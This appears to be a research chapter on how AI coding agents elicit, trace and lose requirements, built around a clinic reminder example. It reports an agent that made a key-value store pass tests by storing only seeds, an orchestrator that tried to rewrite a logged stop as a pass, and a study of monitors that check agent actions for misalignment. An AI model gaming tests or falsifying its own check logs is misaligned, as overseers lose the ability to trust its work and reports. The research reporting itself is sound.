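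In the main experiment, models also played both human roles, with DeepSeek-R1 as the non-expert and Qwen3-235B as the expert. Each of the 37 test cases was based on a real website. The score measured how fully the document covered the intended requirements.

The first baseline was a coding tool (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI) writing the document without asking questions. The second was a free-form conversation with the simulated user.

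| Model | No questions | Free conversation | Requirement tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The tree improved coverage over free conversation by 33% for GPT-5, 9% for Claude and 54% for Gemini. The headline 54% overstates the tree's benefit because free conversation worked so badly for Gemini. Compared with asking no questions, the gains were 39% for GPT-5, 4% for Claude and 19% for Gemini.

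Free conversation did worse than asking no questions for two of the three models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the no-question documents came from coding tools with their own instructions. Still, it suggests that a chat with the user doesn't automatically produce a better specification. When Zhou and colleagues tested the parts of their system separately, multiple-choice questions alone improved coverage of the core functions by 4.7%, and adding the tree, updated by a smaller model, brought the gain to 11.7%.

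The size of the gains is uncertain for another reason. For GPT-5, the reported overall gain over free conversation is 16.7 percentage points, but the largest gain in any of the five parts of the document is 12.8 points. An average would not normally rise by more than every one of its parts. Simple averages of the five parts still favor the tree over free conversation for all three models, with relative gains of about 18% for GPT-5, 11% for Claude and 31% for Gemini.

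The advantage carried over to websites that Claude Opus 4.5 built from the documents. As judged by a model, the sites built from the no-question documents satisfied 33.8% of the requirements, compared with 65.6% for those built from the tree's documents.

### What simulated users leave out

The researchers reconstructed the "intent" in this experiment from websites. They collected the visible parts of each site, and a model added public information and wrote a requirements document. Another short text stood in for what the owner might have first typed. Like the hidden lists in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the requirements document describes a finished design, which may differ from what the owner first wanted.

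The simulated user has access to this document throughout. It never forgets a requirement or tires of questions, and it starts with a preference on every topic in the document. A real clinic manager may never have considered whether a patient with two appointments should get one text or two.

Zhou and colleagues checked the simulator against people. They gave human annotators the target document and an unfinished conversation, and asked them to answer the model's next question. Two annotators chose the same answer 72.2% of the time, so even with the whole intent written down, people disagreed about what it implied for more than a quarter of the questions. DeepSeek-R1 matched the answers the annotators agreed on 67.7% of the time, which makes the simulator not much worse than a person at this task.

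The researchers chose DeepSeek-R1 partly because GPT-5 and Claude couldn't play a non-expert convincingly. Neither model answered "don't care" or "don't know", as real users often do.

The researchers also tested the system with one real person, a hired non-expert who worked through ten cases with GPT-5 using requirements the researchers had supplied. Coverage rose as the conversations went on, which is encouraging, but one person pursuing someone else's goals can't show how the method would work for the public.

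One of these conversations shows that users answering multiple-choice questions can end up just approving the model's own defaults. The project was a tool for monitoring website speed. The model asked about the alerts, the definition of "slow" and the regions to cover, and marked one option in each question as recommended. The user answered "recommended" to the first two and chose global coverage for the third. The target document asked for a command-line tool and a way for other programs to connect, but the finished specification had neither.

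"Don't care" answers can help a model learn what not to ask. Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model with a penalty for every question that got this response. Its conversations became shorter, and average coverage rose slightly, from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding feedback from the simulated expert raised coverage to 55.9%. The weakness of the penalty is that a model could avoid it by asking only about topics on which everyone already has an opinion, and so miss problems that users haven't noticed.

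### Asking with pictures

For images, people often find it easier to choose than to describe. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, built a system that shows the options as pictures. Someone who types "an app icon for hiking" might see a mountain, a backpack, a pair of boots and a trail, and click on one. The system then chooses its next question by multiplying the importance of each feature by the model's uncertainty about it:

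score = α × (−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

α is the feature's estimated effect on the result, and pᵢ is the estimated probability that the user wants option i. If two options are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the model thinks one has a 95% chance, it is about 0.29 bits, so the feature would have to matter more than three times as much to get the same score. The estimates come from a language model imagining what the user might want, so this system can have ClarifyGPT's blind spot too. If the model imagines a mountain every time, it won't ask about the main subject.

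In a study of 128 people working on their own ideas, those who used the system rated the match between image and intention 19.8% higher than those who wrote prompts by hand, with no increase in workload. That gain is the combined effect of the questions, the pictures and the automatic writing of the final prompt.

Tests with simulated users help to separate the effect of asking questions from the effect of using the formula to choose them. On a set of professional design tasks, one measure of similarity to the target image was 0.471 for the original prompts and 0.513 after automatic rewriting. It reached 0.596 when a model asked questions without the formula, and 0.613 with it. Most of the improvement seems to come from asking questions at all, and the margins of error are wide enough that the formula may add nothing on this measure.

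### Freelance jobs with and without questions

*SWE-Clar*, published in October 2026, has the most direct evidence on how much questions help with larger projects. Its 100 tasks are based on real software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and some project files, and can question a simulated client that has the full requirements, with no limit on the number of rounds.

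The conversation ends when the agent decides it knows enough, and two separate runs begin from that point. In one, the agent builds the software and submits it to acceptance tests. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants. The runs are separate so that these questions don't reveal missed requirements to the agent building the software. A task counts as passed only if the software passes every test.

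The researchers also ran two of the cheaper models without any client conversation, and again with the complete requirements.

| Model | Information | Tasks passed | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No questions | 6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Questions to the client | 49% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Complete requirements | 75% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | No questions | 5% | 35.1% |
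| GLM-5.3 Flash | Questions to the client | 39% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Complete requirements | 71% | 96.2% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between no conversation and complete requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Both effects are much larger than CONTRA's on short programming tasks. A model can often guess the conventional solution to a small programming problem, but a client's business rules have no conventional version to guess.

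However, part of the improvement has little to do with what clients care about. The tests depend on how the software is started and what form its inputs and outputs take, so an agent that never asks can build something useful and still fail because it chose a different format. Quiz scores rose by 30 and 38 points. The quiz also covers these details, but it is a fairer measure of understanding in this respect.

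The simulated clients were also unusually reliable because, unlike real clients, they had a second model checking every reply before the agent saw it. That model requested changes to 561 of 4,418 replies. About 300 of those first drafts were wrong. About 42 of them were still wrong after the check, and the revisions introduced errors into about 16 replies that had been right.

Agents often stopped asking too soon. They could ask any number of questions and had instructions to clarify anything critical, but on average, the nine models tested had fully learned only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements when they ended the conversation. Agents can work out some of the remaining requirements from the project files. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks.

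Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues study the same skill in existing software with Ambig-SWE, a 2026 benchmark that *SWE-Clar* uses for comparison. The agent gets a report of a software problem with some information left out, and can question a simulation of the person who reported it. The benchmark measures both how much information the agent recovers and whether its repair passes the tests.

An agent can get an answer and still misunderstand it. On hidden requirements that the client in SWE-Clar had explained in full, between 2.8% and 6.4% of the agent's quiz answers were wrong, depending on the model, and another 2.4% to 14.9% were incomplete. GPT-5.6 Luna received full explanations of 201 requirements, but got about six of them wrong and left something out of about 30 more. Failing to ask is a much bigger problem, but a misunderstood answer may be harder to notice because both sides believe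 they have settled the matter.

More chances to ask questions can even make results worse. In a further experiment, the same two models could keep questioning the client while they wrote the code. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. Their quiz scores also fell, so coding wasn't the only problem. The researchers suspect that once the agents had written code based on old assumptions, they mixed up those assumptions with the client's new answers. Stronger models may cope better. In the real Upwork conversations behind the tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange.

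## How a wrong reading carries into plans, code and tests

When a specification contains a wrong clause, agents usually carry it into the plan, the code and the tests. The tests then pass because they contain the same mistake. Correcting the clause later may not fully undo the mistake, since models tend to build on what they have already written. How much extra work the delay causes is less certain than software engineers often assume.

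### Clause 2 from specification to test

Under clause 2 of the clinic draft, the reminder goes out 24 hours before the appointment, but the manager wanted it two working days before (R2). Suppose the manager approves the draft and an agent builds from it.

| Stage | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Specification | The system sends the reminder 24 hours before the appointment. |
| Plan | Every five minutes, send reminders for appointments that start 24 hours from now. No calendar of working days is needed. |
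| Code | send time = appointment time − 24 hours |
| Test | For an appointment at 10 a.m. on Monday, the text goes out at 10 a.m. on Sunday. |

Each row follows correctly from the one above it. The manager wanted that text to go out on Thursday, but a developer could not learn this from the table. The test passes because its expected answer and the code both come from clause 2, so more tests of this kind would also pass.

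If a developer who knew the clinic corrected the code to send the text on Thursday, the test would fail, and an agent told to make every test pass would probably change the code back.

The mistake also worsens the one in clause 14, which cancels the appointment if the patient doesn't reply within 12 hours. If the reminder goes out on Sunday morning, the cancellation comes at 10 p.m. that day, when nobody is at the clinic to offer the slot to someone else. With a Thursday reminder, staff would at least have had Friday to fill the slot.

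Fixing the specification means changing a few words. The code needs more work, because the system now has to account for weekends, public holidays and the days the clinic closes. It also has to handle a patient who books on Friday for Monday, after the reminder should already have gone out. That case was rare with a 24-hour reminder.

Having a different model write the tests wouldn't help much. It should test for 24 hours if it works from the specification, because clause 2 requires it, and it may well guess 24 hours even if it works only from the manager's sentence. A useful tester needs different information, such as how the clinic refills its slots.

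Automated review can still find other problems, such as missing tests. In *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026), agents built a command-line game that passed all 43 of its tests. A reviewing agent then found promises that no test covered, such as that the game keeps nothing between runs. It noticed these gaps even though it ran on the same model as the coder. After further work, the build passed 47 tests and the reviewer found no more gaps. But when a clause is wrong and well tested, like clause 2, there is no missing test for a reviewer to find.

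### When the missing detail arrives late

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what models do when they learn the details of a task gradually. They split 600 instructions into pieces called shards. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. The first shard gives the general aim and each later one adds a detail. One maths problem opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later shards reveal that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

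A simulated user revealed at most one shard (a piece of the instruction) per turn, until the model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out. Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models got the whole instruction at once. Rewording explains little of the drop, because models given all the shards in one message kept 95.1% of their original score. When the shards were spread over several turns, the models' best runs got 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction over two turns was enough to cause the problem.

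The models often answered before they had the details and filled the gaps with assumptions. On the code and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 points out of 100 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth, though this is only a correlation. Answers also grew during the conversations, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the full instruction. Laban and Hayashi think the models kept adding to their old attempts without removing the assumptions in them.

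A side experiment on four of the tasks gives better evidence:

| How GPT-4o received the details | Average score |
|---|---|
| All shards in one message, in a new conversation | 90.9 |
| One shard per turn | 59.1 |
| One shard per turn, then all of them again in a final message | 76.6 |

In both the first and last rows, the model had every detail in a single message. It still scored 14 points lower in the last row, where the main difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own attempts.

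These models are old, but *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) still found a loss when it tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on the same kinds of task. The size of the loss depended on both the model and the task, and models that did well on full instructions didn't always have a small loss.

They also replayed finished conversations with the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". This raised scores by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some would have helped by luck, since about six replacements were tried per conversation, but a check on one model found a gain beyond what rerunning the conversation gives. So a model's own replies do some harm, but removing them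 usually changes little. Much of the damage may come from spreading the details over many messages.

The loss seems to be smaller for questions with short factual answers. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models, some of them from 2026, on questions that required looking things up. Spreading a question over several turns lowered answer quality by 11.7% on average, even though the study scored the best answer in each conversation rather than the last.

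Training can also reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports closing most of the gap by training models on their own answers to complete instructions and teaching them to wait to answer until they have the details. This should help when a manager mentions the two working days in a third message, but not when the manager never states a requirement, which is more likely for R10 (the text must not reveal the medical speciality).

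### Rewriting the same text many times

Each stage of a software project restates the one before it, so small changes can add up even if the first reading was right. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng et al., 2025) tested how such changes accumulate, mainly with translation. Small models translated short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times, seeing only the latest version each time. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined instead, and after 100, a small car received compensation.

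The loss was much slower through French or German than through Thai. It also occurred when the models only rephrased English text and were told to preserve its full meaning.

A low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, limited the distortion. With the temperature near zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed about the same. A strict prompt with instructions not to add, omit or change any detail also limited the distortion.

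Both measures help preserve a text, whether or not it is right. If the specification gives 24 hours, a careful low-temperature pipeline will deliver 24 hours. Showing every agent the manager's original sentence would be a sensible precaution against later losses, but it wouldn't fix clause 2 either, since the sentence doesn't mention the timing.

Current models still damage text over many steps. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions, and giving the models tools didn't help. The errors were few but severe, so a reviewer who samples a few paragraphs could miss them.

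### Where coding agents lose the requirements

A failed test at the end of a project doesn't show where the mistake began. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark designed to find out, using 163 bug fixes and new features from real Python and Java projects. For each task, the researchers used the developers' finished change to reconstruct what the request had left implicit, and then a plan for carrying out the request. Another model compared each agent's work with these references.

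In one task, a program for importing data removes spaces from tab-separated files when it shouldn't. The request omits the requirement that the program keep handling comma-separated files as it does now. An agent that changes the code for both formats fixes the reported bug and creates another. Older tests for comma-separated files might catch the new bug because they predate the agent's reading of the request, but the clinic has no such tests.

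The researchers ran three coding agents with six models each. Coverage of the expected plan fell in the same order for all three:

| Agent | Where to edit | How to make the change | Constraints and validation | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79.7% | 64.5% | 41.6% | 32.8% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37.1% | 28.5% |
| OpenCode | 43.8% | 31.1% | 24.8% | 33.0% |

An agent can therefore find the right file and still leave out many of the constraints the change has to respect. The figures probably exaggerate the fall, because opening a file leaves a clear trace in the record of a run, while an agent can respect a constraint without mentioning it. OpenCode had by far the lowest coverage but solved slightly more tasks than the others, so low coverage doesn't necessarily mean bad code.

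The judging model also assigned each failed run to the earliest stage at which it went wrong. That stage was understanding the requirements or planning in 46.7% of all runs, or about two thirds of the failures. Misunderstood requirements were the most common cause of failure for most combinations of agent and model. Choosing the earliest stage favours this result, because a run that misses a requirement and also contains a coding error counts only as a requirement failure. Some of the "implicit requirements" may also just be choices the original developers made. Still, the result fits the clinic example, in which the code correctly implements a wrong reading of the instruction.

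Passing the visible tests can be misleading for whole projects too. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) had six coding models build software from vague requirements and let them question a simulated user. The best overall score was 38.2%, and the models consistently did better on the examples they could see than on the more demanding tests.

### The requirement gap and the model gap

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe the general problem. An agent keeps revising a program P until an evaluator E, such as a set of tests, accepts it:

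E(P, R, M) = pass

The *requirement gap* is the difference between the written requirements (R) and what the people responsible actually want. The *model gap* is the difference between the assumptions about the program's environment (M) and the real world. "Model" here means a description of the environment, not an AI model. Revising the program (P) changes neither R nor M, so both gaps remain however many times the agent revises it.

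An *evaluation gap* occurs when E accepts a program that breaks R even under the assumptions in M. More tests can narrow this gap, and a formal proof can close it. In the clinic example, clause 2 is a requirement gap. The assumption that the number on file belongs to the patient is a model gap, and corresponds to the domain knowledge K in Zave and Jackson's framework.

Their main example comes from *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), in which agents were asked to build key-value stores and make them as fast as possible. A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. After about 12 rounds without progress, one store suddenly became about six times faster. It returned the right values and passed its tests, but a surprised reviewer found in the code that it no longer stored the values.

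The test program had generated each value from its key and a small "seed" number. The agent noticed this, kept only a 16-byte seed for each key, and recalculated the value whenever someone asked for it. In an example specification from the paper, 250 million values of 100 bytes each would take up 25 GB, well over the memory limit of 8 GB, but the seeds would need only 4 GB. The store would be useless for a real customer's data, which no formula can regenerate.

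Krentsel and colleagues find both gaps here. The requirements didn't include keeping whatever values users supplied, and the test data was predictable, unlike real data. The model gap alone could be to blame, because the example specification does require a read to return the last value written. Either way, the fix must come from outside the loop. Liu and colleagues recommend test values that the agent can't reconstruct, and extra checks such as restarting the store to see whether the data is still there.

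A gap in a specification can do damage even without optimisation. In another run, Liu and colleagues set a memory budget of 8 GB, and the agent built a system that used all of it while idle and crashed within 30 seconds of testing. The person who wrote the specification had assumed that any sensible design would leave some memory free. The crash made this failure easy to find, but the fault in the clinic's system would be harder to notice because the system would run smoothly for years.

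Agents can also widen the requirement gap by inventing requirements. Krentsel and colleagues describe agents acting on an invented rule while the written requirements stay the same, so a reviewer could in principle notice the mismatch. Clause 14 is part of the specification, so code that follows it shows no mismatch, and anyone who later checks the code against the specification will object if the cancellations are missing.

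For the same reason, they argue, adding reviewers doesn't help with these gaps if the reviewers all work from the same documents. Someone with authority has to judge whether the requirements are right, or evidence has to come from actual use. At the clinic, that evidence might be a rise in empty slots after the reminders begin.

### Does a late correction cost more?

Software engineers often say that a mistake in the requirements costs 100 times as much to fix after delivery as at the start. The figure goes back to Barry Boehm, whose *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) drew on data from large projects. In 2001, Boehm and Victor Basili repeated the 100-fold figure but put the ratio for small, non-critical systems at about 5 to 1.

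Menzies and colleagues tested whether problems take more effort to fix later in "Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?" (2017), using 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Problems that teams fixed in later phases did not consistently or substantially take more effort than those they fixed soon after introducing them. This is strong evidence against the claim that delay multiplies the effort in every project. However, the teams followed a disciplined method with regular reviews, which may have kept late problems small, so the result might not hold for less careful teams.

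Neither source settles the question for clause 2. Menzies and colleagues measured the effort to resolve a problem, which leaves out the harm it does before anyone notices. For the clinic, that harm may well be greater than the repair effort, because each week with the wrong timing leaves more slots that staff can't refill, however long the repair takes.

AI agents are making repair cheaper. The median cost of building one of Liu and colleagues' key-value stores was $63. At such prices, a team could correct the specification and rebuild the program instead of patching it. This affects how many questions are worth asking beforehand. In the earlier example, an hour of questions was worthwhile because a wrong guess took 8 hours to repair. If rebuilding takes only one hour of someone's time, the expected rework falls from 2.4 hours to 0.3, and guessing looks better. But that holds only if somebody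 notices the mistake quickly and it has done little harm by then, because rebuilding the program won't restore patients' appointments already cancelled because of clause 14.

The team also has to correct the right document. If an agent starts again from the manager's sentence, it will probably choose 24 hours again. If the team corrects clause 2 but keeps the old tests, the new program will fail them, so someone has to find every test that came from that clause. Links between clauses and code, which the next section covers, would make those tests easier to find.

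An agent that rebuilds instead of patching doesn't have to work around its earlier assumptions. GPT-4o's better scores in a new conversation are weak evidence that this helps, since those tasks were much smaller than a clinic's reminder system. But the agent also makes all the other open decisions again. Clause 9 specifies only "a reasonable time of day", so a rebuild that fixes the two working days might also start sending texts at 7:30 a.m.

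## Tracing each clause of a specification back to its source

Reviewers who could trace each clause of a specification to its source would know which parts the person asked for and which the model supplied. They would notice clause 14 of the clinic draft, which cancels appointments when patients don't reply, but not that R10 (the text must not reveal the medical speciality) is missing.

### Forward and backward links

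*Forward* tracing goes from a requirement to the code and tests that implement it. *Backward* tracing goes from the code to its requirement, and from the requirement to the person, conversation or document it came from. If the clinic corrects clause 2, a forward link leads to the test that still checks for a text on Sunday. A backward link would have shown earlier that nobody at the clinic had chosen 24 hours.

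In 1994, Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein published "An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem", based on studies involving more than 100 practitioners. They distinguished between links from the specification to later work, such as design and code, and links back to its origins. Most of the problems that people blamed on poor traceability came from the links to origins.

Finkelstein remarked in *Tracing Back from Requirements* that people discussed the origins of requirements much less often than the links between designs and requirements. Mucha, Kaufmann and Riehle (2024) reviewed 77 articles on origins from 1992 to 2022 and still describe origins as the much less studied topic. One likely reason is that code and specifications are files, while many requirements come from conversations that nobody recorded.

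Human analysts also have to fill gaps. In *An Analysis of Traceability in Requirements Documents*, Takahashi and Yamamoto (1995) studied how specifications correspond to the incomplete and ambiguous problem descriptions that customers provide. The analysts identified missing information, filled it in and decided which parts of the problem the system would cover. When a model does this work, the instruction, the conversation and the files it read usually remain available as text, so it should be easier to link the specification's clauses to them. But many of the model's choices come from training and have no page to link to.

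### Four labels for the clinic's clauses

A simple way to apply backward tracing to elaboration is to give each clause one of four labels:

- Stated: the instruction contains words that require it.
- Implied by context: it follows from the instruction together with something a reviewer can look up, such as a file, an earlier message or the purpose of the system.
- Default: the draft had to settle the point, and the model picked a common answer without evidence about this person.
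- Unexplained: nothing in the instruction or context leads to it, and the draft could have done without it.

Here are six of the fourteen clauses, with the labels a careful reviewer might give them.

| Clause | Words it links to | Label | Compared with what the manager wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Text the number on file for every patient with a booking | "Text patients a reminder" | Stated | Right, if the number is the patient's own |
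| 2. Send it 24 hours before | "before their appointment" | Default | Wrong: two working days |
| 7. No reminder for a cancelled appointment | "their appointment" | Implied by context | Right |
| 9. Send at a reasonable time of day | None | Default | Too loose |
| 11. Log every reminder | None | Unexplained | Welcome |
| 14. Cancel if no YES arrives within 12 hours | None | Unexplained | Harmful |

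A clause without a source may be an unwanted addition, but its label isn't enough to decide that. Clauses 11 and 14 have the same label, and the manager would keep one and delete the other. The labels are more useful for deciding what to read first. The instruction clearly states only clause 1 of the fourteen, so skipping just the stated clauses would save a reviewer very little time. A reviewer who started with the defaults and the unexplained clauses would reach clauses 2, 9 and 14 early.

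Tracing in the other direction, from the instruction to the clauses, can find omissions, but only of things that somebody wrote down. If the manager had written "Text patients a reminder in their preferred language" and no clause mentioned language, the phrase "in their preferred language" would have no linked clause. In the real instruction, every phrase has at least one clause, so this check doesn't detect that R10 is missing.

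The table also depends on someone noticing that clause 2 contains two decisions. The manager asked for a reminder "before their appointment", and the model chose the 24 hours. A model that labels the clause as a whole could call it "stated" and quote the manager accurately, but the clause would still have the wrong meaning. Labelling each number separately would avoid this mistake. It wouldn't help with clause 1, where the assumption about phone numbers is wrong even though the phrase is right.

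### Do links help developers?

The best-known experiment on traceability tested forward links. In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability when evolving and maintaining a software system?*, Mäder and Egyed (2015) gave 71 people real maintenance tasks from two existing programs. Participants had links for only half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend less on programming skill.

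A blog post by the software company itemis describes the paper's experiment, which compared programming tasks done with and without links to the relevant code. The experiment used four tasks for GanttProject, a scheduling tool, and four for iTrust, a web application for medical records. Clicking a link opened the relevant file and highlighted the code. Across 461 completed tasks, the average time fell from 889 seconds without links to 678 with them, a reduction of 24%. The share of correct solutions rose from 50% to 74%, the basis for the paper's figure of "50% more correct solutions".

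These are large effects, but the participants received the links ready-made, so the results don't account for the work of creating them. The participants also worked on other people's code, and links would probably help the original developers less. Some participants found the links confusing and wanted comments that explained them.

*The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) also describes a follow-up on open-source projects, which found a significant relationship between how well links supported work on a component and how many defects it had. This evidence is weaker, because teams that keep good links may be more careful in other ways.

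Neither study tested links from requirements to their origins. Forward links from clause 2 would help a developer find the scheduling code faster, and the developer would then implement the 24 hours correctly.

### How accurately models find links

When nobody recorded the links between requirements and code files, a model can try to reconstruct them. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three standard datasets. The search is hard because only about 1% to 5% of the possible requirement-file pairs are true links.

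The usual method first retrieves files whose wording resembles the requirement, then asks a model about each one. It can't recover a file that the first step missed. In one example, the requirement is that when a tourist submits feedback about a site, the system stores the feedback and adds the site to a list of visited places. Six files implement this, but existing methods of this kind find only the two whose wording is close to the requirement's.

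Banerjee and colleagues instead gave a model one requirement and the entire codebase, and told it to prefer false alarms to missed links. In another version, one agent argued for links and a second argued against them. Each then challenged the other's list, and a third agent decided. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from their averages.

| Method | True links found (recall) | Proposed links that are true (precision) | Links to review for every 100 true ones in the project |
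|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval first | 42.3% | 43.6% | 97 |
| One model reads everything | 80.9% | 17.8% | 450 |
| Debate | 71.0% | 24.5% | 290 |

With debate, a reviewer would have to reject roughly 220 wrong links to get 71 right ones. That may be worth the effort for a medical device, but most teams wouldn't do it every week.

Models seem to do somewhat better when they link requirements to other documents. *TraceLLM* (2026) reports F2 scores of 0.68 and 0.69 on two such datasets. F2 combines precision and recall, giving recall more weight. The debate method's F2 was 0.495, although scores on different datasets aren't strictly comparable.

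Linking the clinic's fourteen clauses to a seven-word sentence takes hardly any searching. The difficult part is judging whether the words support each clause. Some recent work on interviews comes closer to this problem. *Generative Goal Modeling* (2025) links goals to phrases in a transcript by checking whether each goal follows from what people said. It also looks for requirements that the interviewer missed (omissions) or introduced from their own knowledge (additions).

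Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, separate requirements that people stated from those a model inferred, and link both to transcript excerpts. They tried this on twelve interviews about cybersecurity operations. For an inferred requirement, the excerpt shows only what prompted the inference, so somebody still has to ask whether the person wants it.

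Longer records make plausible but wrong links more likely. Dąbrowski and colleagues prepared a test that links nine development goals of the Rust programming language to more than 80,000 chat messages. In their pilot, plausible links often needed checking against the surrounding discussion. They don't measure recall in the main study, because nobody has a complete list of the true links.

### Requirements recovered from code

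When no instruction survives, a team sometimes asks a model to work out the requirements from the code. Korn, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, had GPT-5.4 mini do this for a student project and for the desktop version of the messaging program Mattermost. An agent picked out the lines of code that seemed to implement each requirement, and PhD students judged whether those lines did.

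The evaluators found no implementation for 7 of the 114 requirements that the model presented as implemented: 6 of the 58 from the student project and 1 of the 56 from Mattermost. Korn and colleagues suggest that well-maintained code makes the task easier, but the evaluators may also have missed more mistakes in Mattermost because it is more complex.

The evaluators relied on the lines they were shown, so a failed search could make a supported requirement look unsupported. They may also have accepted evidence too readily. As a control, the researchers had asked the model for some requirements that the code did *not* implement. Their tables imply that the evaluators judged 38 of these 41 to be implemented. Korn and colleagues conclude that the model kept describing features that existed. But if the evaluators were partly at fault, more than seven of the 114 requirements were actually unsupported.

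Even a perfect result would only confirm that the requirements match the code. If the clinic's program sends texts 24 hours ahead, a model can recover clause 2 from the code and link it to the right line, even though the manager wants the texts sent two working days ahead.

### Checking the evidence for an action

Provenance analysis is the study of where a piece of data came from and what happened to it along the way. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, apply it to agents that send emails, move money or change files. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, intercepts an action before it happens and makes three checks:

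1. The tool must suit the task. If the user asks to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends Daniel money fails.
2. The values must come from the context. An amount of $300 fails here, but $1,700 would pass if the user owed two months' rent at $850.
3. The context must not support a different action equally well. If a user only says to "handle" a payment request, paying it fails, because declining it would also fit.

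The third check can be written as

InterpProven(t, a) = ¬∃(t′, a′) ≠ (t, a): Admissible(t′, a′)

where t is the tool, a is the set of values given to it, and an action is admissible if it passes the first two checks. In words, no other admissible action may exist for the same step. The model that makes this check doesn't see the action the agent proposed, so it can't simply invent reasons for it.

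She and her colleagues compared the system with two simpler methods. One asked a model directly whether the action was misaligned, and the other asked it to consider the evidence, but in a single prompt. The figures are averages over eleven models.

| Measure | Direct question | Evidence in one prompt | Three separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned cases missed, mostly vague requests | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
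| Misaligned cases missed, workplace tasks | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Correct cases stopped, mostly vague requests | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful workplace tasks stopped | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

Asking for evidence accounts for most of the improvement in detection, and separating the checks mainly helps with vague requests and avoiding needless stops. The rise from 10.9% to 14.5% was not statistically significant, but it comes from only 34 cases, so a real increase is quite possible.

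Specifications are harder to check this way. ProvenanceGuard exempts free-form text, such as the body of an email, from its check on values because an agent is supposed to compose that text itself, and most of a specification is free-form text. The system could still treat "24 hours" as a value and reject it because nothing in the instruction supports it. But it would also reject the 15-minute retry in clause 10, which the manager would welcome. Stopping at every default would interrupt the manager constantly, so collecting the unsupported values into one list would work better.

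The system also takes the agent's own plan as given. Suppose the plan for the clinic includes "free up slots by cancelling unconfirmed appointments". Clause 14 can then be traced to the plan, but the model wrote the plan too.

### Can a model's own account be trusted?

The model that wrote the clauses has read the instruction and can label the sources of fourteen clauses in seconds. But the labels are also generated text, and the model may produce a likely explanation instead of an accurate one. Agents also leave out decisions. In the test of the Claude Code plugin described earlier, the agent's own account omitted almost half of the decisions that the plugin found.

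In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) examined records that agents kept of their own work. In their workflow, the user approves each document before the next stage, and a reviewing agent checks it against a fixed list of defects. During implementation, an *orchestrator* (the agent that assigns tasks) compares the project's files with an earlier inventory after each block of tasks. It must stop if a file that no task mentioned has changed. Almost all of these rules are only instructions to the model.

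The study covers nine pieces of work in seven projects. The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six came from a program that synchronised files with the cloud, and only one came from an agent carrying out a task. The check led to a stop in only four of the 11 cases. In another case, the orchestrator logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the entry to a pass, but the original entry survived because the script edited the wrong row. Abdo and Brom also found undeclared changes in checks that the orchestrator had recorded as clean.

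The workflow's designers, who were also its only users, ran this small study, and Claude Code did much of the analysis. The study can't establish how often agents falsify records. But one attempt to falsify them is enough to show that an agent shouldn't be able to edit the log of its own checks.

The reviewing agent did something close to source labelling. Its serious objections included 15 to technical claims without proof, 8 to the omission of earlier decisions and 6 to decisions that first appeared in the specification. In its first review of every specification, the agent found at least one problem it considered serious enough to block approval. Nobody checked how many of these findings were correct.

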